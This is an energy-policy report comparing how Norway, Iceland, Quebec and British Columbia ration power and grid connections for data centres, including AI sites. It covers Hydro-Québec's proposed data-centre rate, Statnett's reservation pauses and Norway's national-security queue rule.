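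Forecasts of data centre power use in Norway have risen quickly. In 2023 NVE thought data centres might use 8 TWh by 2040. By 2025 it expected them to use 6 TWh in 2030, and it now expects 8 TWh in 2030. A few projects can change the total greatly, and two sites accounted for most of the growth in 2025. Restrictions elsewhere may send more demand to Norway. Denmark paused new grid connections in March 2026, and Sweden, the Netherlands and Ireland have also introduced limits or other measures to manage long queues.

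Icelandic projects are much smaller. Landsvirkjun (2026) announced in June that it would supply the operator Borealis with another 12 MW of firm power for its data centre at Blönduós, in northern Iceland. The atNorth contract in Akureyri is the same size. Reaching 1,000 MW would take more than 80 such contracts. Iceland's data centres already use about 3.5 per cent of the country's electricity, a larger share than Norway's do.

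These regions could make room for a very large site if they chose to. Norway could export less electricity, and higher prices would reduce some industrial customers' use. The Norwegian energy ministry told Argus that it expects prices to dampen demand from heavy industry and other sectors. But a 1,000 MW site running at 70 per cent of capacity would use about 6 TWh a year, more than the growth in data centre demand that NVE forecasts for Norway between 2025 and 2030.

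### The regions' share of frontier compute

The largest AI sites now have more power capacity than all the data centres in Norway, Quebec or Iceland. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that in November an Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI developer Anthropic, had about 1,037 MW of IT power, ahead of Colossus 2, still at 946 MW, and OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. IT power covers computing equipment but not cooling. With the 20 per cent that Epoch AI normally adds for companies such as Amazon, New Carlisle could draw about 1,240 MW. The data centres of all three hydropower regions total about 1,070 MW, counting Norway's connected capacity, Quebec's peak and Iceland's current use.

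Epoch AI infers many of its figures from satellite images of cooling equipment, and expects about four in five to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. An error of that size could change the ranking, but a 12 MW contract in Iceland would still be far smaller than New Carlisle. Planned sites are larger still. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028. Running at full power all year, it would need about 24 TWh including cooling, which is more than Iceland generates in a year.

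Frontier compute is concentrated in the United States. Every site that Epoch AI names as a record holder for computing capacity since August 2024 is there, from Google's at Papillion, Nebraska, to Meta's Prometheus in Ohio. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) finds that North America also accounted for 80 per cent of the power in proposals made in 2025 for data centres above 100 MW. Electricity alone does not give a site large computing capacity. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI.

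Companies keep many of their chip numbers secret, so electricity use is a rough substitute for measuring each host's share of computing. The world's data centres used nearly 500 TWh in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures that NVE cites. Norway's used 3.3 TWh, about 0.7 per cent of that. Quebec's would use 1.8 TWh if they ran at their peak all year. Iceland's use about 0.6 TWh. Together, the three hosts account for little more than 1 per cent of the world's data centre electricity use. Their share of frontier compute is probably smaller, since much of this electricity goes to other work. For example, TikTok stores data at Hamar, and Bitdeer mines cryptocurrency at two Norwegian sites.

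### Why much queued capacity is never built

Joining the Norwegian grid queue is free, as Reynir Jóhannesson, who heads the country's data centre industry association, points out in *Datasenterindustrien om strømkøen* (Valle, 2026). The article's headline describes the queue as containing "a lot of air". A company with no customer and no financing loses little by applying, and one that wants a single site can apply in several places and build where it gets a connection first. Data centre requests totalled 9,829 MW, according to an answer given to Stortinget, the Norwegian parliament, in the 2024–25 session. A third of this was for projects that Statnett had not finished assessing or did not consider mature.

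Projects with reserved capacity can fail too. Many depend on lines that the grid company has not yet built, and by the time the lines are ready, the customer may have gone elsewhere or the price of power may have risen. NVE's *Metode for framskriving av strømforbruk i datasentre* (2026) estimates that a project takes five years on average from reserving capacity to opening its first phase. An AI data centre then needs another three years to reach full operation. On that timetable, a site that reserved capacity in 2026 would open in 2031 and reach full operation in 2034.

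NVE discounts reserved capacity when it forecasts how much power data centres will use. In March 2026 data centres had reserved 3,500 MW, which would use 21.5 TWh a year if companies built all of it and ran it at 70 per cent of capacity. NVE counts a quarter of a project's demand if it has only a reservation, half if the company has decided to invest, and three-quarters once construction has begun. It leaves out projects that are still in the queue. A 1,000 MW project with a reservation but no investment decision would count as 250 MW, or 1.5 TWh a year. After also allowing for construction time, NVE forecasts that data centres will use 8 TWh in 2030, including the 3.3 TWh they already use.

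The percentages are largely a matter of judgement. NVE says that companies have cancelled few Norwegian data centre projects so far, and it will not know for some years whether it has discounted them too heavily. It bases its caution mainly on other industries. Plans for battery factories shrank as Chinese competition grew, and grid requests for hydrogen and ammonia production fell from about 5,100 MW to 3,400 MW in a year. Many data centres planned in Norway around 2019 were also never built. But today's projects have richer backers who are willing to pay more for power, so more of them may be built.

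Statnett has tried to remove weak projects from the list by setting stricter readiness tests for the largest ones, including those that already have a reservation or a place in the queue (Statnett, *Modenhetskrav for forbrukstilknytninger ≥ 100 MW*, 2026). Its November pause now affects even sites that were close to opening. Only 6 of the 24 data centre reservations due before 1 August 2027 can proceed as normal (Sævold, *Disse nært forestående datasentrene rammes av Statnett-frysen*, 2026).

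## How Quebec and British Columbia ration power for data centres

In Quebec, a minister compares each data-centre project with others that would use the same electricity, and may refuse it even where the grid has room. Norway instead puts data-centre companies that want power in a queue. Quebec introduced its system after years of inviting data centres in. In 2026 Hydro-Québec also asked the provincial energy regulator to let it charge large data centres almost twice as much. British Columbia, another hydropower province, has set aside a fixed amount of capacity for data centres and makes them compete for it.

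### From recruiting data centres to selecting them

Quebec began trying to attract data centres in 2016, according to *Data centre regulation in Québec*, a guide by the Canadian law firm BLG. It offered cheap power and a cold climate, and hoped to strengthen its "digital sovereignty", meaning control over its own data and computing. Hydro-Québec had surplus electricity in those years and needed buyers. The surplus has since gone, so each large new customer now competes with electric heating, factories and exports for supply.

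In 2023, Quebec began requiring ministerial authorisation for new projects of 5 MW or more. The threshold for cryptocurrency miners is 50 kW. Five megawatts is low by AI standards, so the rule applies to many ordinary corporate data centres as well as any site large enough for frontier compute.

Bill 69, which Quebec adopted in June 2025, strengthened the minister's control. BLG explains that new or expanded facilities now face closer scrutiny of their economic, social and environmental effects, and must contribute to provincial aims such as decarbonisation or regional development. Operators must also report more once their facilities are running. The law also amended the provision under which Hydro-Québec later requested a separate customer class, with its own rate, for data centres.

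BLG lists selection criteria such as jobs, investment, energy efficiency and recovered heat. None of the criteria it lists depends on who uses the computers, although the aim of digital sovereignty suggests a preference for sites that serve Quebec's own companies. The minister has enough discretion to favour a site with local customers, but an applicant can't tell how much that would count.

### How an application proceeds

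A company that wants 100 MW near Montreal applies to both Hydro-Québec and the Ministry of Economy, Innovation and Energy, describing its power needs, technical plans and the benefits it expects to bring. The ministry and Hydro-Québec then compare the project with other applications, and filing early gives it no priority.

Quebec and British Columbia look for the greatest benefit per megawatt, so a bigger project has no automatic advantage. For example, a 20 MW site with 40 permanent jobs would do better on employment than a 100 MW site with 100. This puts frontier computing at a disadvantage because it needs a lot of power and few staff. A company can improve its chances by reusing its waste heat or generating some of its own electricity.

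The minister can refuse the project, defer it or approve it provisionally. A company whose project is deferred can discuss improvements with officials and wait. Provisional approval comes with a letter that sets deadlines and conditions, such as better energy efficiency or a financial guarantee. If the company meets them, the government issues a final authorisation, which can hold the company to a timetable, to the benefits it promised and to a deadline for signing a connection agreement with Hydro-Québec.

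Cain, Google's expert in the rate case, notes that the government can revoke an authorisation if the company departs from its terms. Cain also complains that companies can't tell from the published criteria how officials apply them, or what they would be told about the reasons for a rejection.

Companies with an authorisation may take years to use it. In 2025 the 20 data-centre contracts that the new rate would cover had an authorised capacity of 662 megavolt-amperes, a unit roughly equal to megawatts for this kind of customer. According to Hydro-Québec, peak demand under these contracts was 187 MW and consumption over the year was 1.27 TWh. More than 70 per cent of the authorised capacity was therefore idle or still lacked the buildings and chips to use it. Companies that already have authorisations can keep growing however strictly the minister selects new applicants, and they could account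 for more than half of the growth in peak demand that Hydro-Québec forecasts for data centres by 2035.

### The rate that Hydro-Québec proposes

Hydro-Québec filed its proposal on 18 February 2026, as case R-4333-2026. Data centres with at least 5 MW authorised would pay 8.71 cents per kWh, plus C$32.70 a month for each kilowatt of peak demand. A site whose average use is 95 per cent of its peak would pay 13.4 cents per kWh in total, before any credit for taking power at high voltage. Hydro-Québec puts the average price at 13 cents, compared with the 6.82 cents these customers pay now.

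A site with less steady use would pay more per kWh because it would spread the monthly charge over less energy. At the average use implied by the 2025 figures, about 78 per cent of peak, the price would rise to about 14.5 cents per kWh.

Hydro-Québec's *Texte proposé pour le nouveau tarif visant les centres de données* (2026) would require a customer to pay each month for at least 75 per cent of its highest demand of the previous winter. A site that peaked at 60 MW in January would pay the monthly charge on 45 MW in July, even if it drew only 20 MW.

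Customers would also have to commit to a schedule for increasing their demand over up to ten years. If a site exceeded the scheduled level by more than 10 per cent, it would pay 17.42 cents per kWh for the electricity it used in those hours. If its highest demand over 12 months stayed below 60 per cent of the schedule, it would pay C$92.28 for each kilowatt below that mark.

It is unclear how much a data centre would pay for falling short of its planned power use. Consider a site that planned for 100 MW but reached only 40 MW, 20 MW below the 60 MW threshold. In *Comments on R-4333-2026 Proposed Tariff for CB and CD Customer Class*, a report for five smaller data-centre and cryptocurrency companies, Yauch (2026) treats the charge as yearly, which would make it C$1.8 million. Cain describes it as a monthly rate, which would total C$22 million a year if Hydro-Québec collected it every month.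 Cain lists billing frequency among the points that the proposed text leaves open.

From 1 November 2026, existing customers would get a 38 per cent discount that would shrink every April and end on 31 March 2030. The transition would last less than three and a half years, but Hydro-Québec calls it a five-year transition, counting five yearly prices from 8.06 cents in 2026 to 13 cents in 2030.

The proposal's credits for interruptions would be too small to give a data centre much reason to accept one. A customer that lost its supply for an hour or more, or cut its use at Hydro-Québec's request, could ask for a refund of the monthly charge for that time. A 100 MW site would get back about C$4,500 for an hour. An idle hour would cost the owner about C$110,000, based on the earlier estimate of C$960 million a year for chips, buildings and other non-electricity costs.

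Hydro-Québec also wants to let applicants offer to pay more than the standard rate. Applicants would make the offer in their connection request, and if the project passed review, the higher price would still need the regulator's approval. Cain reports that Hydro-Québec has never had such a clause and intends it to help applicants stand out when power is scarce. The clause would add an element of bidding to a system that otherwise selects projects on their benefits, and it would suit a wealthy AI developer better than a local hosting company.

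### The case for charging more

Hydro-Québec's main argument is that a data centre on the ordinary rate, which the old dams keep low, pays less than it costs to add the power it needs, and other customers cover the difference. The utility therefore wants data centres to pay roughly what new supply costs: 12 cents per kWh for energy, and about 2 cents for the capacity to deliver it at the winter peak.

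Data centres with a combined demand of 1,000 MW, running at 95 per cent of capacity, would use 8.3 TWh a year. If that power cost 13 cents per kWh to supply and the data centres paid 6.82 cents, other customers would have to cover about C$515 million a year, or roughly 0.3 cents on every kWh they used. In *Hausse des tarifs d’Hydro-Québec*, Reynolds (2026) reports that Hydro-Québec says it wants to keep these costs off household bills, not slow the industry's growth.

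The utility also wants Quebec to "take full value" from its collective wealth, and it cites precedents such as Chelan and Grant counties in Washington State, whose public utilities own dams on the Columbia River. Both have adopted special rates that protect existing customers from the cost of rapid growth.

Consultants from Dunsky defended the proposal before the regulator in October, according to Global News' *Consultants for Hydro-Québec defend proposal to double energy costs for data centres*. The utility's experts argued that the rate would still be lower than in most neighbouring jurisdictions and that higher costs may not deter new data centres, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Google, other industry actors prepare to face Hydro-Québec in data centres hearing* (2026). Yauch objects that the comparison covers few data-centre rates and that power in neighbouring markets has long been more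 expensive than in Quebec. The comparison offers little to customers that chose Quebec for its low price.

The consultants are probably right that a higher rate won't deter sites with the newest AI chips, since doubling the price of power would raise their yearly costs by less than 6 per cent. Smaller companies with cheaper equipment are more exposed. Gabriel Angeli, founder of the Quebec data-centre company First Block, told the regulator on 7 December that no Quebec cloud company could afford the new rate. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and his claim is sweeping. But if foreign AI developers can absorb the rate and local firms can't, it would work against the province's hopes for digital sovereignty.

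### Do data centres cause the higher costs?

Google objects that Hydro-Québec would charge one group of customers for costs that many others also cause. Cain cites the utility's estimate that data centres would account for about 16 per cent of the growth in electricity demand up to 2032. Electric vehicles, greenhouses and new factories account for much of the rest, yet those users would still pay rates based on average costs. The new power plants would also benefit all customers. In a dry year, for example, wind farms let Hydro-Québec keep water in its reservoirs.

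The 16 per cent figure dates from October 2022, before the AI boom, and the share could now be higher. Hydro-Québec also points out that a single new data centre can need several hundred megawatts, far more than a greenhouse. But it acknowledges that any growth in demand, whatever the customer's business, may require investment in the network. If a data centre and a new factory each add 50 MW of steady demand, they add much the same cost, so Google is right that cost alone doesn't justify different prices.

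The utility's better reason for the difference is what Quebec gets in return for the power. At the December hearing, its lawyers stressed how few people data centres employ. Yauch, a witness for the smaller companies, conceded under questioning that an aluminium smelter employs many more, and that the regulator may consider jobs and other social benefits. Yauch still argued that the cost of electricity should come first.

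Google's expert and Yauch also argue that large, steady customers can lower everyone's rates by sharing the grid's fixed costs. Yauch cites a study by the research institute EPRI, which found that a 10 per cent increase in data-centre capacity reduced household prices by about 0.4 per cent. This evidence is hard to apply to Quebec, where new supply costs several times as much as power from the old dams. Fixed costs per customer fall when existing plants have spare capacity, or when new plants cost about the same as old ones. Cain accepts that other customers may bear extra costs when new supply is more expensive than the average.

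Yauch's argument about the size of the charge is stronger. Hydro-Québec bases its estimate on wind contracts from a 2023 tender. Yauch compares those contracts with newer ones in British Columbia and Nova Scotia, and with the cost in New Brunswick of balancing wind power, which means adjusting other power plants as the wind rises and falls. The table uses these figures to recalculate the price, in cents per kWh.

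| Part of the cost | Hydro-Québec's estimate | With Yauch's comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Energy from new wind farms | 8.3 | 6.3 to 7.4 |
| Balancing the wind power | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| New transmission lines | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Capacity for the winter peak | 2.0 | 0, if the site stops at the peak |
| Total | 13.8 | 8.1 to 9.2 |

The right-hand column uses the assumptions most favourable to a data centre on nearly every line. Wind farms may be cheaper to build in Nova Scotia than in Quebec, and balancing may cost more in Quebec, which plans to add about 10,000 MW of wind power. Even so, the total is well above the current rate of 6.82 cents. Yauch's figures support a smaller increase than Hydro-Québec wants, but they also suggest that data centres now pay less than the cost of new power.

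Export prices also support Hydro-Québec's position. Yauch reports that the utility's exports earned an average of 14.4 cents per kWh in 2025, and uses this to argue that it could resell any power that data centres failed to take. But if a neighbour will pay 14.4 cents, Hydro-Québec gives up more than half the power's value by selling it to a data centre for 6.82. The comparison has limits, since Hydro-Québec exported little in 2025 and could choose the most profitable hours. The 2024 average was only 10 cents.

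Yauch would rather make data centres reduce their use at the winter peak than charge them all for new capacity. Cryptocurrency miners in Quebec already do this. Hydro-Québec can make them cut their demand to 5 per cent of its maximum for up to 300 hours a winter, with two hours' notice and no compensation. In 2025, Quebec's demand exceeded the capacity of its older, low-cost supply for only 21 hours. A data centre that shut down for those hours would lose about a quarter of 1 per cent of its yearly running time.

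Hydro-Québec says data-centre customers want continuous, reliable power. Many do, but that doesn't explain why the utility offers no cheaper rate to those that would accept interruptions, as some AI training sites could. Such a rate would still have to cover the cost of the energy these customers use during the rest of the year.

### Customers who are already connected

A company that built in Quebec at 6.82 cents can't easily move when the price rises to 13. Google announced a C$735 million data centre at Beauharnois in 2021. Cain argues that the system already serves existing customers, who don't need new power plants in the way that newcomers do. Cain would keep existing customers on their present rate until a full review of Hydro-Québec's costs, and set a separate rate for new sites.

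Yauch adds that the first increase, 18 per cent, is well above the 10 per cent that regulators in British Columbia generally treat as a "rate shock". The next wind farms aren't due before 2031, so customers would start paying for new supply years before it arrived.

Hydro-Québec's answer is the transition discount, and it notes that Virginia, Arizona and New York also apply special terms to existing customers. Google's objection is persuasive for the 187 MW that data centres already used in 2025. But the same customers have permission to use some 475 MW more, and supplying it will require new power just as a new site would. The regulator could keep the old rate for present use and apply the new one to growth, which seems a better compromise than either side proposes.

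Cain also criticises the charges for missing the agreed schedule, because Hydro-Québec hasn't shown that its losses are as large as the amounts it would collect. A customer with low demand could have to pay both these charges and the minimum bill for the same unused capacity. Hydro-Québec replies that the charges encourage companies to forecast honestly, so that it doesn't build lines for demand that never comes. It introduced a similar charge for other large customers in 2025, and several data-centre operators have challenged that charge in court.

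The rules could also be too weak to stop customers from reserving power they don't use. Cain describes a customer that reserves 100 MW, reaches 60 MW in December and then draws only 45 MW until November. It would pay neither the shortfall charge nor any extra under the minimum bill, while other companies went without the unused capacity. Google wants customers to be able to return up to a tenth of their reservation or 50 MW a year, whichever is less, as long as Hydro-Québec hasn't yet spent money on their behalf.

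Many American utilities ask for firmer commitments than Hydro-Québec does. Dominion Energy in Virginia, which supplies more data centres than any other utility, requires 14-year contracts. Customers pay for at least 85 per cent of their contracted grid capacity, and owe the remaining minimum charges if they leave early. Hydro-Québec's proposed text has no exit fee, though Yauch notes that the utility can require a financial guarantee for up to 20 years to cover the cost of connecting a customer. If the AI boom ended, Quebec could therefore be left with power plants it didn't need, even after charging a higher price for a few years.

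### The October court ruling

Data-centre companies have also fought the plan outside the regulator's hearing. In January 2026 the provincial government issued two decrees supporting higher rates, one for data centres and one for cryptocurrency miners. Quebec law lets the government tell the regulator its economic, social and environmental concerns, which the regulator must then consider. The Gouvernement du Québec's *Décret 89-2026* (2026) is headed as a statement of such concerns, but it also specifies that the data-centre rate should reflect the cost of new supplies instead of the average cost. Hydro-Québec and Google mainly disagree on this point.

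Keel Infrastructure, HIVE Digital Technologies and Flumen Energy asked the Quebec Superior Court to strike down the decrees. MTL Blog's *Hydro-Québec maintains plan to boost rates for data centres despite court ruling* (2026) reports that Justice Élif Oral did so on 26 October. The judge held that the government may express concerns to the regulator but can't impose an outcome on it, and that the government had stretched the word "concern" beyond its ordinary meaning. Oral rejected the companies' claim that the government had acted in bad faith to harm their industry, finding that the decrees fitted its wider efforts to deal with a tighter electricity supply.

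The ruling doesn't prevent the regulator from approving the rate, and Hydro-Québec has maintained its request. But the utility can no longer rely on the government's decree and must justify the rate with evidence. Google also loses an argument, because Cain's report argued that the proposal failed to meet the decree's aims.

The Quebec government keeps most of its authority over data centres. The judge limited ministers' influence over the rate that all large data centres pay, but not their choice of projects. Jocelyn Allard, who heads the association of Quebec's industrial electricity users and welcomed the ruling, points out that ministers can still refuse any project above 5 MW or negotiate a special contract with its own price. The elected government and a regulator whose independence the courts will protect therefore share control over electricity for data centres.

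### A pending decision and calls for a moratorium

The regulator hasn't yet decided on Hydro-Québec's new rate. Its hearing resumed on 7 December for two weeks, after the date Hydro-Québec had wanted the rate to start. BLG expected a decision by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and the later date now looks more likely.

The Parti Québécois, which favours independence from Canada, won the October election and will be in government when the decision is made. After the court ruling, the province's justice department declined to comment and its energy department didn't immediately respond. Allard wants the new government to publish a clear energy plan and confirm the regulator's independence. Until it does, companies have little guidance beyond the system it inherited.

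Some groups want a moratorium on data centre approvals in Quebec. The environmental organisation Équiterre called for one in November, asking the province for a proper analysis before it offers electricity to "American billionaires", according to CTV News' *Data centres* (2026). Équiterre's petition *Notre électricité doit servir au Québec, pas aux milliardaires* argues that most proposed sites belong to foreign companies, that Quebec can't supply them all without compromising its own needs, and that households may end up paying. It also raises the loss of farmland and growing economic dependence on foreign firms.

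In Quebec, any data centre of 5 MW or more needs the minister's approval to connect, so Équiterre goes too far when it claims that the province has no law or clear rule on data centres. Its complaint about clarity is fairer, and Google's expert, on the opposite side of the debate, makes a similar one. A moratorium would give the government time to publish firmer criteria, but demand would keep growing unless the moratorium also covered existing authorisations.

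### British Columbia's competition

From 2026, British Columbia reserves 300 MW for AI data centres and 100 MW for other data centres, according to Hydro-Québec's survey of other provinces. The province auctions both blocks and bars cryptocurrency miners from bidding. Mines, mills and other established industries get their power without competing in the auctions. BLG lists British Columbia and Quebec among the provinces that allocate electricity by economic and environmental criteria, which suggests that price alone doesn't decide who wins.

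Without the separate block for AI, AI developers could outbid everyone else. For a 100 MW site full of new AI chips, paying one more cent per kWh adds about C$9 million a year, less than 1 per cent of the site's total cost. The same increase would affect an ordinary data centre much more. The separate block leaves ordinary data centres 100 MW for which they compete only with each other. Quebec's proposed clause for higher offers includes no such protection.

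A fixed block also limits how much new demand British Columbia takes on. If companies won all 400 MW and ran their sites at 70 per cent of capacity, they would use about 2.5 TWh a year, and the province could plan for that amount. Quebec's minister can approve any amount, so the province can accept an unusually good project, but its future demand is harder to predict. Neither approach leaves much room for the largest AI sites. A company that won British Columbia's whole AI block would have less than a third of the capacity of Amazon's site at New Carlisle.

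A data centre that secures power can still face local concerns. *Welcome or Not?* (Watson, 2026) reports that AI proposals in British Columbia, from Terrace in the north-west to Kamloops in the southern interior, have prompted questions from residents and calls for new rules.

Hydro-Québec reported in February that Ontario and Manitoba had paused data-centre connections while they decided on a policy. By August Ontario had its own rules on grid access, power costs and local approval (Friesen, 2026, *Four provinces set different rules for data centres*). A developer that fails to secure power in Quebec or British Columbia can try Alberta, which BLG finds more flexible because it relies more on fossil fuels.

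## How Norway and Iceland allocate power and grid connections

Norwegian grid companies must offer a connection to anyone who asks, and must strengthen the grid if it is full. They may judge whether a project is ready to go ahead, but not whether the country needs it. Unlike in Quebec, no minister chooses which data centres get electricity. During 2026 the government gained the power to make exceptions to the duty to connect for national security, and politicians began planning special rules for data centres. In Iceland, a company that wants power has to persuade a producer, usually the state-owned Landsvirkjun, to sell it some.

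### From request to connection in Norway

In Norway, a company that wants 100 MW for a new site needs planning permission from the municipality and capacity from the grid companies. NVE, the energy directorate, must also license any major new power lines. *New resolutions on data centres from the Norwegian Parliament*, an overview by the Norwegian law firm Schjødt, points out that no national body decides how many data centres the country should have or where they should be built.

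A company that wants a grid connection in Norway sends its request to the local grid company, which forwards it to Statnett, the national grid operator, if the main grid has to carry the extra load. The grid companies then assess the project's "maturity", meaning whether its owner has shown a real need for the power and the ability to carry the project out. A mature project gets a reservation if the grid has room and otherwise joins the queue.

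A project's place in the queue depends on when it met the maturity requirements. A project that met them in March stays ahead of a better-financed one that met them in June. Once a project has a reservation, it must make reasonable progress to keep it. Projects still in the queue face looser demands, since their owners don't know when their turn will come.

Reserving grid capacity is free. Customers help pay for the equipment that connects them, but not for the capacity. When the connection is ready, the customer signs an agreement with its grid company and can buy electricity on the open market or from any willing producer, so the connection is harder to get than the electricity.

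Small users in Norway avoid most of this, because grid companies must reserve capacity for customers that need less than 5 MW. Data centres below that size, which is also the threshold for ministerial approval in Quebec, can therefore avoid the queue. In Norway's far north-east, Statnett found that most new requests below 5 MW came from small data centres and cryptocurrency miners, so it cut the limit there to 1 MW.

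### The battery factory that became a data centre

Freyr, a battery company, lost its reserved grid capacity in northern Norway after it stopped work on a factory. It had asked for power in 2020 through an industrial grid company, which asked the regional grid company, which asked Statnett. NVE found that the regional company had confirmed the order by email, and that Statnett never sent a separate letter confirming the reservation.

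Freyr announced in November 2023 that the project was on hold, and Statnett cancelled the reservation in February 2024. Freyr then planned a data centre in the same building. The data centre project met the maturity requirements on 31 December 2024 and had to start again in the queue.

Freyr complained that its 2020 reservation had carried no conditions and that Statnett was applying newer requirements retroactively. It had invested billions of kroner expecting to get the power, and it said the building would not stand empty. Statnett replied that a free reservation isn't a contract and that all grid customers had paid for the capacity over many years. The factory was already late, and Freyr had said it would not go ahead without 10 billion kroner in public support, which the state had already refused.

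The energy regulator, RME (2026), sided with Statnett and in June sent Freyr's appeal to the board that makes the final decision. RME argued that grid companies would break the law if they let a reservation last indefinitely without conditions, because it would shut other customers out. This seems right as long as there is a queue, but it means a finished industrial building has to wait while Statnett connects projects that may not have started construction.

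The case means that an AI developer can't buy a failed factory project and inherit its place on the grid. Statnett accepts small changes, and thought it would probably have let Freyr switch from battery graphite to battery cells, but it treats a data centre as a new project. Customers already connected have more freedom to change what they do with the power, which is why a cryptocurrency miner's connection at Glomfjord could pass to Nscale.

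### Why Statnett stopped making reservations

In April 2026, Statnett stopped accepting new grid capacity reservations from large users north of the Svartisen glacier. It left existing reservations in place, but if one of those projects drops out, Statnett doesn't offer its capacity to the next in line. It will reconsider the halt every year.

According to Statnett's *Svar på brev* (2026), a letter to NVE, customers have reserved 1,150 MW north of the glacier and nearly 1,000 MW in Helgeland, just south of it. Statnett calculates that they would use about 16 TWh a year if they all built their projects and ran them almost continuously. Without new power plants, this would turn northern Norway's normal surplus of 8 TWh into a deficit of the same size. Statnett doubts the deficit would get that large, because rising prices would discourage some projects or push out existing users.

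The grid could reach its limits sooner. Statnett simulated winters around 2030 with different amounts of new demand north of Svartisen. With about 1,000 MW more than today, the system rarely had to cut anyone off, although margins were very tight in some dry winters. With more than 1,400 MW of new demand, it had to cut some users' supply during 7 to 8 per cent of the winter on average, and for the whole winter in dry years. Reservations already exceed the safer level, and smaller customers have asked for another 120 MW. The simulation assumed new control equipment on the line to Finland, but Statnett now expects that equipment only around 2032.

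High prices might not cut demand enough to prevent a shortage. Many large users have fixed their prices by contract, and all of northern Norway is a single price area. A shortage in the far north therefore raises prices on both sides of the transmission bottleneck, and some of the factories that use less power in response are south of it, where their cuts don't help. Statnett, the national grid operator, is studying whether to split the area in two.

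In May a majority of Parliament's energy committee backed proposals to fit more customers onto the existing grid. The majority wanted the government to consider smaller safety margins and more conditional connections, according to Moja Norwegia's *What's Next for Electricity in Norway* (2026). The left-wing Red Party objected that data centres would benefit most from conditional connections, because their backup generators let them accept a risk of disconnection that many factories can't.

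The nationwide pause of 9 November has a different technical cause. Large data centres can change their power use so quickly that they make the grid harder to keep stable. Statnett therefore paused new reservations for them, technical approvals for their equipment, and pending applications to connect directly to the highest-voltage lines, according to Enerdata's *Statnett pauses new grid capacity for data centres in Norway* (2026).

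The pause does little to help industries waiting in the queue. Teige (2026) reports in *Flertall for strengere datasenterregler. Rødt vil ha stans* that Statnett will keep holding capacity for data centres that are ahead of other customers in the queue. Sites that already have their technical approvals can also connect. The energy minister told Parliament that these sites could add up to 900 MW before the pause ends, more than all the data centres connected in November.

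### When national security overrides the queue

Since 1 July 2026, section 3-8 of Norway's Energy Act has let the government order grid companies to move a particular customer to the front of the connection queue. Until then, the authorities could ration power among connected customers in a crisis but could not reorder the queue on security grounds, according to Sands' *Prioritisation of Grid Connections in Light of National Security Considerations*. Parliament had asked for better access to electricity for the defence industry. The shortage of grid capacity had even affected a submarine base at Ramsund, in the north.

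The cabinet makes the decision itself. Under the ministry's proposal, it must show that the customer's need for power is directly and critically linked to national security, and that the customer tried the ordinary process and looked for alternatives. That threshold is high, but the definition of national security interests is broad, covering economic stability and the basic functioning of society as well as defence. A data centre that runs hospital or government systems could plausibly qualify, so the provision may help the industry as well as hurt it.

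Other customers can lose capacity that they have reserved but not capacity that they already use. CMS's *Changes to the Norwegian Energy Act and the Norwegian Data Centre Regulation* (2026) quotes the ministry as explaining that capacity counts as in use only once the customer has a connection agreement and its meter readings have reached the national database. Spending money on a site is not enough. To decide how much capacity is in use, the ministry would look at both the amount in the agreement and the equipment the customer has installed.

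This is awkward for data centres because companies usually build them in phases. Suppose an operator has planned a 200 MW site and the government wants 100 MW for a munitions factory on the same part of the grid.

| Part of the site | State of the work | Could the government reassign the capacity? |
|---|---|---|
| 40 MW | Connected, with servers running | No |
| 20 MW | Covered by the connection agreement, but the halls are empty | Unclear |
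| 60 MW | Halls finished and chips delivered, but no connection yet | Yes |
| 80 MW | Land and a reservation | Yes |

The government should limit the harm to others, so it would presumably take the 80 MW first, but it would still need 20 MW from the finished halls. Leaving 20 MW of chips and buildings idle would cost their owner about C$16 million a month, based on the earlier estimate of C$960 million a year for a 100 MW site.

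The owner would have trouble recovering that money. The ministry expects that grid companies will normally not be liable, because they don't control the decision. The state owes compensation for a valid decision only where the constitution or the European Convention on Human Rights requires it. The owner could try to sue the munitions factory under the general law of damages, but the Energy Act contains no specific right to compensation from the customer that benefits. The ministry considered a compensation scheme but decided against it for now. CMS advises operators to protect themselves in their contracts, which would pass part of the risk to the AI developers that rent their halls.

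The new rule, which lets the government reassign reserved grid capacity, gives operators a reason to connect early and fill each hall before starting the next. It also makes a large reservation worth less as security for a loan. At Kvandal, near Narvik, nearly all the capacity was still only reserved in June 2026, so the government could have reassigned it. But the threshold for reassignment is high enough that most operators should worry more about ordinary delays.

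### Sarpsborg and the factories that want to electrify

The developer DC Sarpsborg has proposed a 300 MW data centre in Sarpsborg, in south-eastern Norway. The neighbouring municipality, Fredrikstad, asked how the data centre would affect factories that want to replace fossil fuels with electricity. The industrial company Borregaard, which has a plant in Sarpsborg, wanted a fuller study of how much electricity established industries could still get.

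The planning process may not fully explain the project's effect on the power system. *Data Centers Want the Power Europe Needs to Cut Emissions* (Teige, 2026) reports that the municipal executive approved a study programme in September. The study will give an overview of that effect but leave out detailed work on grid capacity, the regional power balance and electricity prices.

The grid company won't compare the two projects either. It can assess whether the lines can carry 300 MW, but it can't give Borregaard priority on the grounds that a cleaner factory would do more for the climate or employ more people. If the data centre meets the maturity requirements first, it goes first. A factory owner may need longer to meet them, for example because it has to redesign its furnaces before it can say how much power it wants. The effect on prices might be a bigger problem than the queue. At 70 per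 cent of capacity, a 300 MW site would use about 1.8 TWh a year in a region that already depends on power from its neighbours at peak times, which would tend to raise the price for everyone there.

In central Norway, data centres account for 1,646 MW of the 2,792 MW waiting for a connection. Fish farms, battery factories and other industries make up much of the rest. Statnett concluded that strengthening the grid wouldn't be enough to accommodate all the mature projects, and that without new generation nearby the region could run short of power in a dry year.

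The consultancy Menon Economics estimated for the Norwegian government that growth in data centre demand could add 5 to 11 øre per kWh to power prices by 2035, depending on the region and the amount of growth. Power-intensive industries paid an average of 42 øre per kWh in 2025. Menon assumed that no one would build extra power plants in response, so its estimates are probably too high if Norway builds any.

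### The licensing system that Parliament rejected

In 2025 members of the Socialist Left Party proposed requiring a national licence for every new data centre. Parliament rejected the proposal on 12 March 2026 but adopted two milder resolutions. One asked the government to assess how useful different data centres are to society, including their effects on jobs, security and the power system. The other asked it to propose a ban on new data centres for cryptocurrency mining.

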